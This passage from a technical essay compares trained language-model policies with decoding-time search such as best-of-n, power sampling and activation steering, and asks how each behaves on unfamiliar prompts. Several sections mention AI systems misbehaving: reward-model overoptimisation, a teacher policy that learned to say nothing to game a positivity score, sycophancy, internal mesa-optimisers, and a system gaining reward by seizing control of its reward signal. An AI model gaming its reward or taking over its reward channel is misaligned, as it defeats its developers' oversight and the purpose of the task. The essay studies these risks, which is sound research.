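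Marino and colleagues list this as one of the basic limits of a plain learned mapping, which can't respond when the objective changes because it takes in only the situation. They compared it with a semi-amortised network that receives the gradient of the objective and uses it to refine its choice over several steps. They trained this network on one estimate of the value of actions, then switched it, without retraining, to a different estimate from a learned model of the robot's physics. Its performance immediately matched that of a robot trained on the second estimate.

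Now suppose the change is a mistake, and the revised reward model penalises C for its length even though C is the best answer and the only one of the three that tells the reader to see a doctor. The decoding program cuts this advice from 34% of answers to 1%, while the trained model still gives it as often as before. The opposite error is worse. If C is dangerous and training has reduced its probability to 1%, a faulty update that raises its reward from −2 to 2 brings it back to 34% in the decoding program but doesn't change the trained model.

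A reward model can make the same kind of error without an update. It is usually a learned network, so it is amortised too. On an unfamiliar prompt, the decoding program does a fresh calculation, but the score it uses depends on how the reward model generalises.

Stronger optimisation makes errors in the score more harmful. Marino and colleagues found that their iterative network overestimated the value of its actions more than the plain mapping did, because it was better at finding actions whose estimated value was too high. They reduced the problem by penalising actions for which two value networks gave different estimates, and needed a penalty two and a half times the usual one. A less accurate optimiser partly protects a system from a bad objective because it optimises that objective less effectively.

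### Why learned behaviour might stay close to its training

Millidge's argument about safety starts from this difference in flexibility. It goes roughly as follows.

1. A direct optimiser picks whatever scores best on its objective. With enough computation it can find solutions unlike anything it has produced before, so its past behaviour places no limit on what it will do next.
2. An amortised optimiser does not search. What it does in a new situation depends entirely on how its function approximator, the network, generalises.
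3. Networks can't generalise accurately to inputs arbitrarily far from their training data. On unfamiliar inputs they should therefore produce variations on learned behaviour, and not effective new strategies.
4. More data and computation bring an amortised system closer to the distribution of solutions in its training data. If unsafe solutions have little probability there, a more capable system should be safer, and the main danger left is misgeneralisation.

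Millidge concludes that developers could predict much of an amortised system's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs before releasing it, and that this behaviour would probably stay close to what the system did before. Developers can control an amortised system through its training data as well as its reward function, whereas with a powerful direct optimiser almost everything depends on getting the reward function right.

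In chess, for example, a search program needs only the rules and a lot of computing time to play moves nobody has seen, while a network that learns from examples needs millions of games and plays in the style of those games.

The claim about direct optimisers fits a chess program better than it fits most decoding-time methods. However mistaken the reward is, best-of-n can raise an answer's probability at most n-fold, which limits how far it can depart from the reference model, and that model is itself amortised. Token-by-token reward guidance has no such cap, so a large enough weight on the reward can push the text towards outputs that the reference model would almost never give.

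A result from Shu and colleagues is a precise version of the claim about learned systems. They consider an encoder with unlimited capacity that trains on noisy inputs, and assume that the ideal answers have a suitable mathematical form. Its answer to a new input x is then

f(x) = Σ w(x, xᵢ) · ηᵢ,

where ηᵢ is the ideal answer for training input xᵢ, and the weights w add up to one and are largest for the training inputs nearest to x. However strange x is, the answer is a weighted average of answers to old inputs and can't fall outside their range. This is about as close to learned behaviour as a system could stay, but it doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is any good. If a driver should pass a tree on the left in one training case and on the right in another, the average of the two hits the tree. Nor is there a comparable formula for a large language model, whose answers to strange prompts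 can combine things it learned in ways that no simple average describes.

### Objections to the argument

The most direct objection is that an amortised system may contain a direct optimiser. A commenter on Beren Millidge's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" pointed out that its description of direct optimisation is almost the same as the standard definition of a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that searches internally for an output or plan that scores well on an objective of its own. For some problems, learning to search may be the best way to predict the solutions.

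Millidge accepted that this could happen but thought it would be difficult in current networks, because each run has a fixed number of steps and can't branch as a tree search does. Other commenters were less sure that this would prevent it. Nobody knows what architecture search requires, and a language model doesn't have to fit its search into one run, because each token it writes becomes input to the next run. A model that writes out a plan, finds a flaw and tries another is doing a simple form of search, and models that reason at length before answering do this routinely. If such a model pursues an objective of its own, its developer is worse off than with a decoding program, whose reward function is a separate component that the developer can inspect and replace.

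However, reinforcement learning selects for goal-directed behaviour, and such behaviour does not show whether a network searches internally. A network can learn so many rules of thumb that it appears to pursue a goal competently without comparing any alternatives.

Another objection is to Millidge's appeal to scaling laws, the regular curves by which a network's error falls as its size and data grow. These curves describe error on data like the training data. One commenter asked why they should predict error on other data, since inputs can be unfamiliar in countless ways. The street-directions experiment in Lambert's book supports this doubt, since one kind of training helped on the new directions and the other ruined performance. Both systems were amortised, so knowing that a system was amortised would not have been enough to predict which would fail.

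Staying close to learned behaviour isn't always safe, either. If a model learned the wrong aim, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o may have, it can do harm simply by continuing to do what earned reward before.

Millidge argues that amortised systems are less prone to surprising behaviour because they model a probability distribution over solutions. Critics replied that anything can be described as modelling a distribution. A planner that picks actions with certain probabilities also defines one, so the description doesn't separate safe systems from dangerous ones. A dataset showing how a superintelligent system ought to act in every case would reduce alignment to imitation, but nobody has one.

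The reply is fair, but Millidge's version of the claim does rule out one proposal, which was to ask a future language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI. Millidge objects that a perfect model of today's text would produce what today's writers imagine such a book would contain. This limit on pure imitation applies much less to reinforcement learning, where the model is scored on its own outputs, which may not appear in any existing text.

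Millidge observes that, with unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best solution while an amortised one finds the best summary of its data. But a developer can also use computation to produce data. If a reinforcement learning system explores widely enough, its experience will contain the solutions a search would have found, including unwanted ones, and the network will learn those that earned reward. The safety of the learned system and the safety of the search then depend on the same reward function.

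### Planners that start from learned policies

Many systems combine the two approaches, and how they do so determines how much flexibility is left. In *Control as Hybrid Inference*, Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) used a learned policy to propose a sequence of actions, with a mean and a spread for each action. A planner then sampled sequences around this proposal, shifted the proposal towards the sequences with high reward, carried out the first action and repeated the process.

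In one test of the method, a simulated point had to reach a corner by passing through a small hole in a wall. Early in learning, the policy's proposals were very uncertain, so the planner largely determined the actions. By the end, the proposals were precise and the planner hardly changed them. On a harder task, controlling a running robot, the hybrid learned faster and performed better than either the policy or the planner alone.

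A planner with a confident starting point thus behaves almost like the learned policy, including its outdated behaviour. In the three-answer example, a developer who lowers C's reward to −2 might run best-of-2 on the trained model instead of the reference model. The procedure then returns C only when both draws are C, which has a probability of 0.34², or 12%. This is much lower than the trained model's 34%, but still far above the 1% that the same selection step gives with the reference model.

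### Training that anticipates the search

Developers can also train a model for the selection step that will follow generation. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) scores a policy by how often its answers beat the reference model's when both go through the same decoding procedure, with a penalty for diverging from the reference model. It proves that, for any decoding procedure, the best policy by this score is the solution to the ordinary KL-penalised problem with a transformed reward.

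Their practical method replaces an answer's reward with its percentile u among 100 answers from the reference model to the same prompt, then, for best-of-4, trains on exp(10u). Moving from the 90th to the 99th percentile increases this reward about 80 times as much as moving from the 10th to the 50th. High percentiles matter more because best-of-4 keeps only the best answer, so training aims to make at least one of the four excellent more often. The reward implicit in best-of-n has the opposite shape, with larger increases at low percentiles.

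With PaLM 2, a Google language model, and best-of-4, this raised win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarisation, compared with the strongest other training method. Balashankar and colleagues also trained against an attacker who asks four times and keeps the worst answer. They used a reward that falls steeply for the lowest percentiles, and win rates improved by up to 5%.

A model trained for best-of-4 is less suited to producing single draws. The best reward for single draws is the percentile itself, so a model trained on exp(10u) can't do better on them than one trained on the percentile at the same divergence, and will generally do worse. The behaviour depends partly on the weights and partly on the selection step, and changing either affects how well the other works.

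### Writing the results of search into the weights

Distillation runs the search first and then trains a model to reproduce the results, as BOND and BoNBoN do with best-of-n. A robotics experiment in *Verify, Act, Distill* (Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto, 2026) measures more clearly how much of the gain survives. It used SmolVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The model plans 50 steps of movement, carries out ten and plans again.

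Their search draws eight candidate plans. A separate network, the verifier, scores the first ten steps of each plan. It was trained to give higher scores to movements close to those recorded in successful attempts. The program then carries out a weighted average of the eight plans, in which higher-scoring plans count for more. Averaging works for arm movements but would not work for sentences. For each task, they ran ten attempts with the search, kept the successful ones, and trained a small set of added network weights to produce the averaged plans directly.

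They evaluated the result on 40 simulated tasks, with 50 new starting positions for each.

| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original policy, one plan | 54.1% |
| Original policy with search | 76.4% |
| Distilled from the policy's own successes, one plan | 63.7% |
| Distilled from the search, one plan | 70.6% |
| Distilled from the search, with search | 82.3% |

Search added 22.3 points, and the distilled policy kept 16.5 of them (about 74%) without running the verifier. Searching again with the distilled policy brought a further gain because its candidates were better.

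The search accounts for only part of the 16.5-point gain. Training the original policy on its own successful attempts, with no verifier, already gained 9.6 points. When Hiratsuka and colleagues distilled every attempt, including failures, the success rate was only 64.4%. Knowing which attempts had succeeded therefore contributed a good deal, and that information is not available when the search chooses a plan.

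Distillation also kept a smaller share of the gain from search when the policy had been trained for longer. That policy succeeded 83.2% of the time alone, 90.4% with search and 86.2% after distillation, so it kept about 42% of the gain. Searching again after distillation brought no further improvement. In the main experiment, distillation also reduced performance on 5 of the 40 tasks, and the procedure includes no check for this before the new weights are used.

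The trained weights also apply more narrowly than the search. Hiratsuka and colleagues trained a separate set of added weights for every task, and none carried over to another task. The new starting positions tested variation within a task the policy had already practised. In a harder set of 140 tasks with altered conditions, 66 produced no success in ten attempts, so there was nothing to distil for them. The search could still run on those 66 tasks because it needs only a score for each candidate plan, although the verifier's scores may be unreliable there.

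## New inputs when a reward or likelihood guides the choice of output

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to give careful medical advice, and has a reward model trained on comparisons of English answers. If a user writes in Welsh, a trained assistant depends on how its own network generalises to Welsh, whereas a best-of-n program, which samples several answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest, depends on how the reward model generalises.

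Three components can fail on Welsh prompts. The reward model can misjudge answers. Search is affected by its mistakes on the current prompt, while a trained model carries over only the mistakes the reward model made on training prompts. The reference model can be poor at Welsh, or too likely to write something harmful in it, which hurts both approaches because both start from that model. Finally, the learned policy can fail to generalise to Welsh, which affects only the trained model. Search should therefore hold up better than training where judging answers generalises further than writing them, and worse elsewhere.

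### Errors in the reward model

A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer together, so a strange answer can make its input unfamiliar even when the prompt is ordinary. Overoptimisation often works by favouring strange answers that the reward model overrates.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the classic measurement of this effect. Researchers at OpenAI used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 family models against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and tracked the gold model's score.

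Write d for the square root of the divergence D(π‖π₀). The gold scores followed two simple formulas:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Under that formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Larger proxies and more comparisons made the decline gentler, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters didn't overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

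Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to overshoot it. This does not show that reinforcement learning is safer, because the two methods diverge from the reference model in very different ways. If a model learns to open every answer with "Certainly!", which the reference model does once in a thousand answers, the divergence is 6.9, more than that of best-of-1,000, but nothing of substance changes. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal with very little divergence.

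The researchers therefore also plotted the gold score against the proxy score, which both methods were raising. On that scale the methods looked far more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it peaked higher than best-of-n. The experiment used old models and a synthetic judge, and it varied how hard the methods optimised rather than how unfamiliar the prompts were. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that either method is inherently much better than the other at resisting a faulty reward model.

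### Coverage and the number of draws

Later theory explains why best-of-n gets worse when n is large. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider a single prompt with a true reward that nobody can observe and a learned reward that approximates it. Let ε² be the average squared error of the learned reward over answers from the reference model. They compare a decoding method with some better policy, ρ, and ask how much of ρ's behaviour the reference model already has. Their measure is coverage:

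κ = average of ρ(y) / π₀(y), over answers y drawn from ρ.

κ equals 1 when ρ is the reference model, and it grows as ρ puts more probability on answers that the reference model seldom gives, so a low κ means good coverage. In the earlier example with three answers, a policy that always gives C has κ = 1/0.1 = 10.

Coverage and reward error together limit every decoding method. Huang and colleagues prove that any method will, in some cases, fall short of ρ by at least ¼ · ε · √κ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, this lower bound is 0.05 when κ is 16 and 0.5 when κ is 1,600. More computation can't help because the scores don't contain enough information to find the better answers.

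For best-of-n, leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is at most about

κ/n + ε · √n.

The κ/n term falls as n grows because more draws make a good answer more likely to appear. The ε√n term rises because more draws also turn up rare answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is terrible but gets the top score. Best-of-16 returns such an answer 0.16% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 10%, and best-of-10,000 about 63%. The reward model's average error is tiny and identical in all three cases.

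The number of draws, n, that minimises this bound is proportional to (κ/ε)^⅔. If the reward model's error, ε, is eight times as large on Welsh prompts as on English ones, the developer should draw a quarter as many answers in Welsh. But if good Welsh answers are also rarer, κ is larger, which raises the ideal n. Usually nobody knows κ or ε for a given prompt, so an n that works well on familiar prompts may be far too large or too small on a new one. Even with the ideal n, best-of-n in some cases loses about ε^⅔ when the theoretical limit is closer to ε. For ε = 0.001, that is a loss of about 0.01 instead of 0.001.

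Their remedy relies on pessimism, the principle of distrusting a high estimate where there is little evidence for it. In place of the target π₀ exp(r/β), the algorithm samples from

π₀(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

with λ chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. The program estimates λ from a batch of draws, then applies rejection sampling with these weights. The weight rises in a straight line with the reward instead of exponentially, which makes a big difference for rare answers. Recall the one-in-a-million answer with a 14-point lead, which the exponential target gives more than half the time at β = 1. If all the other answers score the same, the pessimistic target gives it 15 chances in a million. If the high score is right, the algorithm misses an excellent answer, and if it's wrong, the algorithm avoids a bad one.

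This weakness comes from the target distribution, so a model trained to match that distribution has it too. Huang and colleagues point out that the exponential target can fail to meet their guarantee whatever the value of β. They also point out that the same pessimistic penalty works during training.

In their experiments, the pessimistic algorithm mostly prevented losses in accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-8,192 with the small model Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four reward models was 5.6% less accurate than the reference model. The pessimistic algorithm was 0.9% more accurate than the reference model, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-8,192 gained 13.1% and the pessimistic algorithm 12.4%. Many of the differences were too small to be significant. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is because answers were either right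 or wrong, and their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal in that case.

Sriraman and Block argue that methods should be judged by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a method's answers beat the reference model's. Reward models learn from comparisons, so the size of a true reward may mean little. They also measure a reward model's error differently, by how often it picks the wrong one of two answers. Judged by win rate, best-of-n with the right n is as good as any decoding method can be, up to a logarithmic factor, and the pessimistic algorithm can be arbitrarily worse than the best alternative.

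Best-of-n still deteriorates when n is too large, but Sriraman and Block have a simple fix. The program draws many answers and returns a random one from the top 1/M of them, for example one of the best 100 out of 1,600. No answer becomes more than M times as likely as before, however many answers the program draws. If the reward model ranks answers correctly, an answer from the top sixteenth wins about 97% of comparisons.

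The disagreement matters for safety because a win rate counts a slightly clumsy answer and a disastrous one each as a single loss, so rare disasters hardly affect it. Win rate may well be the better measure for a writing assistant. For the medical assistant, I expect most developers to care about how bad the worst answers are, which favours the stricter analysis.

### A test on unfamiliar prompts

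The theory covers one prompt at a time. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tests what happens when the prompts change. The researchers trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations, using answers to GSM8K training questions. The network predicts well for similar answers and badly for unusual ones, so its error roughly measures how unfamiliar an answer is. Their method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's reward and picks the answer with the highest result.

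They drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, another small model, and tested three ways of choosing among them. The tasks were new GSM8K questions, the harder maths problems of MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks mostly outside mathematics. Each cell gives the best accuracy reached with any number of answers, then the accuracy with 512.

| Rule for choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
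|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward minus unfamiliarity | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On BIG-Bench Hard, choosing answers by reward alone gave very poor results, and the penalty only partly fixed this. Ignoring the reward model worked best on both of the less familiar tasks. A model trained on GSM8K with the same reward model might also have done badly on BIG-Bench Hard, but it would not have failed the way search did, by using a misleading score to choose the worst of its own answers.

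Familiarity is a crude guide, though. In one example, a long wrong answer that ignored the required format ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. Some of the benefit may come from favouring answers in the expected format, which is much easier to detect than sound reasoning. A good answer to a new kind of question can also look unusual. Larger versions of the predictor predicted activations more accurately but led to slightly worse choices, apparently because they also did so for the unusual answers they should have flagged.

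### Errors in the reference model

In practice, the KL penalty keeps a policy close to a model that imitates people, when it should keep it close to something the developer trusts. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the imitator and still behave very differently from the people it imitates. Suppose a careful doctor would never recommend a certain drug, but the imitator recommends it once in a thousand answers because it was trained on too little data to rule it out. A policy that matches the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the doctor.

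The main theorem assumes that the imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computer program that might be producing the trusted people's actions. Each program's prior weight halves with every extra bit of length, and the predictor updates the weights as it observes more actions.

1. Choose an event that has never happened before, and a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
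2. Every program in the mixture has a twin that makes identical predictions until the event happens and follows the high-reward policy afterwards. The twin needs L extra bits, enough to describe the event, the reward function and a few other details.
3. The twin's prior weight is therefore at least 2^−L times the original's. Until the event happens, both programs predict equally well, so no amount of data changes this ratio.
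4. Once the event happens, roughly 2^−L of the mixture's weight or more is on the high-reward policy. Switching to that policy costs a divergence of only about L bits, or 0.69 · L with natural logarithms, however long the system then runs.

More training data leaves fewer simple events unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is worrying if the policies with nearly maximal reward are bad, for example because the system can get that reward by seizing control of the reward signal.

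The theorem concerns which policies exist within a given divergence. How a system arrives at one doesn't matter, so it applies to search as much as to training. It also constrains the target distribution that the two approaches share. π* scores at least as well on J as any other policy, and a policy's average reward is never below its J. If the high-reward policy earns v, then

average reward under π* ≥ v − β · 0.69 · L.

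With L = 100 bits, β = 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1, π* comes within 0.07 of v. A perfect training run and a perfect sampler would both reach π*.

Methods differ in how much divergence they can produce. Best-of-n on whole answers needs about 60,000 draws to reach a divergence of 10, so using only 16 draws protects it by keeping the divergence small. A search that selects repeatedly has less protection, because choosing the best of 16 at each of 20 steps allows a total divergence of up to 37. Reinforcement learning has no limit on divergence unless the developer sets one.

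Cohen and colleagues imposed budgets of 10 and 20 in an experiment with Mixtral, an open model. The trained policy played a teacher in a written conversation, the original Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The policy learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get a silent student and the scoring program gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, silence was the natural continuation and used almost none. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better in 85% of comparisons with the smaller budget and 89% with the larger.

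A divergence of 10 corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers keep answering with silence in even that share of real conversations. The experiment supports the idea that simple, inhuman behaviour can require only a small divergence from an imitator. It doesn't test whether maximising reward is itself simple. The experiment used only training, but a search with the same reward and divergence budget would have had the same silent conversations available to it.

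They also propose a different reference model, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns it. The leftover probability goes to asking a human for help. As long as the set contains the true hypothesis, an action the people would never take gets zero probability, so neither training nor search can amplify it. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such a model at scale.

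### Transfer in the learned policy

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives the most direct comparison of how well a trained policy and a search that starts afresh handle new kinds of task. The search uses no reward model. It samples from the power distribution, which raises the reference model's probability for each complete answer to a power α and rescales the results to sum to one, so answers that were already likely become much likelier.

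This is a special case of the familiar target distribution. Since

π₀(y)^α = π₀(y) · exp((α − 1) · log π₀(y)),

it is the target for the reward r(y) = log π₀(y) with β = 1/(α − 1). Karan and Du used α = 4, so β is one third. The reward is never above zero, which satisfies the condition that it must have an upper limit.

The program builds an answer in blocks of 192 tokens and tries ten revisions after each block. For each revision, it picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there on, and accepts or rejects the new version by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model favour likely tokens, sharpens each token's distribution separately, so it gives a different result.

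Karan and Du compared this with GRPO training on the MATH dataset of competition problems. MATH500 is a sample of that dataset's test problems, so they resemble the ones the policy trained on. HumanEval (164 programming problems), GPQA Diamond (198 hard science questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 everyday requests) test the policy on other kinds of task. The AlpacaEval figures are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4-turbo, which also judges the responses. The other figures are percentages correct.

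| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, unaltered | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
| – low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| – power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| – GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unaltered | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| – low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| – power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
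| – GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, unaltered | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.8 |
| – low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.2 |
| – power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.7 |
| – GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.7 |

On the two Qwen models, GRPO training gives better results on maths, which it covered, and power sampling gives better results on programming and everyday requests. This would be expected if learned behaviour transfers imperfectly, but GRPO also leads on the science questions, which were outside its training too. The margins are small, with power sampling ahead on HumanEval by six problems for one model and ten for the other, and GRPO ahead on GPQA by two questions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

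The largest gap in the table, 59.8 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5, is weak evidence of how successful training generalises. GRPO barely improved that model even on MATH500, which tests the subject it was trained on, and lowered its HumanEval score. On the Qwen models, however, training on maths alone raised programming scores by more than 20 points, so the learned policies carried over quite well.

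The two methods also used different signals. GRPO learned from whether answers were correct, while power sampling used only the reference model's own probabilities. Power sampling therefore isn't tied to a particular domain, because the reference model assigns probabilities to programs as readily as to proofs. It also generates almost nine times as many tokens for every answer. Karan and Du estimate that this takes about as much compute as one pass of GRPO training over the same number of problems, but training happens only once. A fair test would train a policy on one reward model, run a search with the same reward model, and compare them on prompts unlike any used to train the policy or the reward model.

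The tasks also measure skill, and a model's likely answers are often its skilful ones, but this is no reason to expect them to be honest or harmless. If a model had only two possible replies to a request and gave the harmful one 60% of the time, power sampling with α = 4 would raise that to 84%. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) warns of this danger and recommends the method only for models that have already had safety training or filtering.

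Ji and colleagues also made power sampling much faster. To choose each token, their method samples short continuations of the promising candidates instead of repeatedly revising its output. This cut the time per MATH500 problem with Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method scored 75.6% on HumanEval, well above both the original method and GRPO. But on a third model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, the programming result reversed. The version trained with GRPO on maths scored 52.4% on programming, compared with 48.7% for power sampling, and also did better on MATH500. Power sampling did better on science, by 36.4% to 33.3%. Which approach transfers better evidently depends on the model and the training run.

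*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves time differently, by revising only where the model was uncertain about the next token. On HumanEval, more than half of the blocks contained no such point, so the method could skip them. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original and scored 75.8% on MATH500, 62.2% on HumanEval and 42.4% on GPQA. Compared with GRPO on the same model, it did slightly worse on maths and better on both unfamiliar tasks.

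Training and power sampling can also work together. When Ji and colleagues applied their sampler to the GRPO-trained DeepSeek model, its scores rose from 49.2% to 50.2% on MATH500, from 52.4% to 54.9% on HumanEval and from 33.3% to 36.4% on GPQA. The gains were smaller than on untrained models, probably because GRPO had already concentrated the model's answers, leaving a later search fewer alternatives to choose from. In a separate check on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 83% of the GRPO model's answers across repeated attempts at the same problem were duplicates, compared with 63% under power sampling.

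## New inputs when the model's internal activations are steered

A developer who wants careful medical advice could also use activation steering. When a user writes in Welsh, the program adds the same vector to the model's activations as it would for English. Steering doesn't need a reward model to judge Welsh answers, but it also doesn't check those answers. The behaviour carries over to Welsh only if the vector shifts Welsh activations in a useful direction and the later layers respond to the shift as they do in English.

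### Building and adding a vector

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built steering vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. For each behaviour, they wrote five positive prompts that bring it out and five negative prompts that bring out its opposite or something neutral. They combined each prompt with 20 questions to get 200 examples and recorded the activations at layer 15. They then subtracted the average for the negative examples from the average for the positive ones, which largely cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as the topics of the questions.

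Bas and Novak tried steering strengths from 1 to 20. Most behaviours became more pronounced up to a low or moderate strength and then faded, while the answers became less coherent and relevant throughout. When the push is too strong, the model can't write sensible text, so it can't express the behaviour either. The size of the difference between positive and negative examples didn't predict how well a vector would work (the correlation across the 50 behaviours was −0.05). A developer therefore has to choose the strength by testing on a set of prompts, and a strength that suits those prompts may be too weak or too strong for others.

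Averaging is the simplest way to get a vector. A developer can instead train a linear probe, a classifier that learns to tell positive activations from negative ones, and use its weights as the vector. They can also optimise the vector directly until the model becomes likely to write a set of example answers. Some newer methods add a gate, a small function that sets the steering strength for each token based on the current activations.

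### A fixed push with no score

The developer fixes a steering vector in advance and the program scores no outputs, so control as inference supplies no target to compare the steered model with. In one special case, though, it is possible to work out what reward a vector implies. Suppose the program adds αv, the steering vector times its strength, to the activations h after the model's last layer, and ignore the final normalisation step. The model gives each candidate token t a probability proportional to exp(uₜ · h), where uₜ is a stored vector for that token. With steering, this becomes

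exp(uₜ · (h + αv)) = exp(uₜ · h) · exp(α uₜ · v).

Each token's probability is multiplied by exp(α uₜ · v) and then rescaled. This is token-by-token reward guidance with a reward of uₜ · v, which depends only on the token, so v favours the same words after every prompt. Developers usually steer at an earlier layer, where the rest of the network turns the same vector into a different change for each context. The implied reward therefore also varies with context, in ways the developer did not choose.

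Like a trained network, a steering vector is computed in advance, but it is a constant rather than a mapping from inputs to answers. Steering could therefore work worse on new inputs, because the vector can't adjust to them, or better, because a constant has little capacity to overfit the prompts it came from.

### Steering as a change to the weights

A fixed vector is equivalent to a change in a layer's bias, so some weight updates are already steering. To find out how much of ordinary fine-tuning a shift in activations can reproduce, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared small changes of both kinds in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes tokens separately. In most current language models it computes

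MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h).

W_d, W_g and W_u are matrices of weights, φ is a fixed non-linear function with derivative φ′, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If steering shifts the input by a small Δh, the output changes by approximately

W_d [ φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh) ].

Fine-tuning leaves h alone and changes the matrices, which alters the output by approximately

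W_d [ φ′(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h) ] + ΔW_d m.

The expressions in square brackets are equal if W_g Δh = ΔW_g h and W_u Δh = ΔW_u h. The remaining term, ΔW_d m, is missing from the steering formula, but a shift added after the MLP can supply it. Adila and colleagues recommend adding the shift at the end of the whole layer instead, where it also accounts for changes to attention, the part of the layer that moves information between tokens.

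Both conditions have h on the right-hand side, so the shift that imitates a weight update generally has to vary with the input. A fixed vector can match the update for one input, or on average over many, but on an input far from that average its effect may be quite different from that of fine-tuning.

Even a shift that varies with the input can't reproduce every fine-tuning update. Adila and colleagues give the example of a layer that computes x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive inputs and zero otherwise. An input of 1 gives 2, and an input of −1 gives −1. Fine-tuning can raise the first output to 4 and leave the second unchanged by tripling the weight on F. Steering that doubles the layer's output gives 4 and −2, and steering that adds 2 gives 4 and 1. However, steering can change the output for −1, which no change to the weight on F can do.

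Adila and colleagues trained shifts of the form W₂W₁h at every layer of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over six reasoning and question-answering tasks, these shifts scored within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning, with at most 0.04% as many trained parameters. A version with fixed vectors fell short by 1.7 to 4.7 points on average, and by 11.8 points on one long-context task. The models were tested on the tasks they had trained for, so these scores measure what steering can express, not how well it carries over to other tasks. The algebra also holds only for small changes.

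### Reinforcement learning in image and video models

Fixed vectors do much better at reproducing the effects of reinforcement learning in image and video models. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, studied models that make a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They took eight public models that other developers had trained to score higher on some reward, such as how accurately a picture matches the prompt. For each one, they froze the original model and, without using the reward, fitted vectors that made its output at every step resemble the trained model's.

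A weight update changes what a layer computes from its input z:

(W + ΔW) z = W z + ΔW z.

The added term ΔW z changes with every prompt and every part of the picture, but the fitted vectors vary only with the layer and a few settings of the generation process, such as whether the step is early or late. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors contain 0.29 million numbers, while the weight update contains 18.8 million.

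The vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain in reward on the six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% on the two video models. A figure above 100% is possible because the vectors were fitted to match outputs, not scores. Averaging the differences in activations, as Bas and Novak did, recovered only 12% to 79%. Meral and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning that could change only the vectors, which produced 104.6% of the original gain for showing text and 103.6% for human preference.

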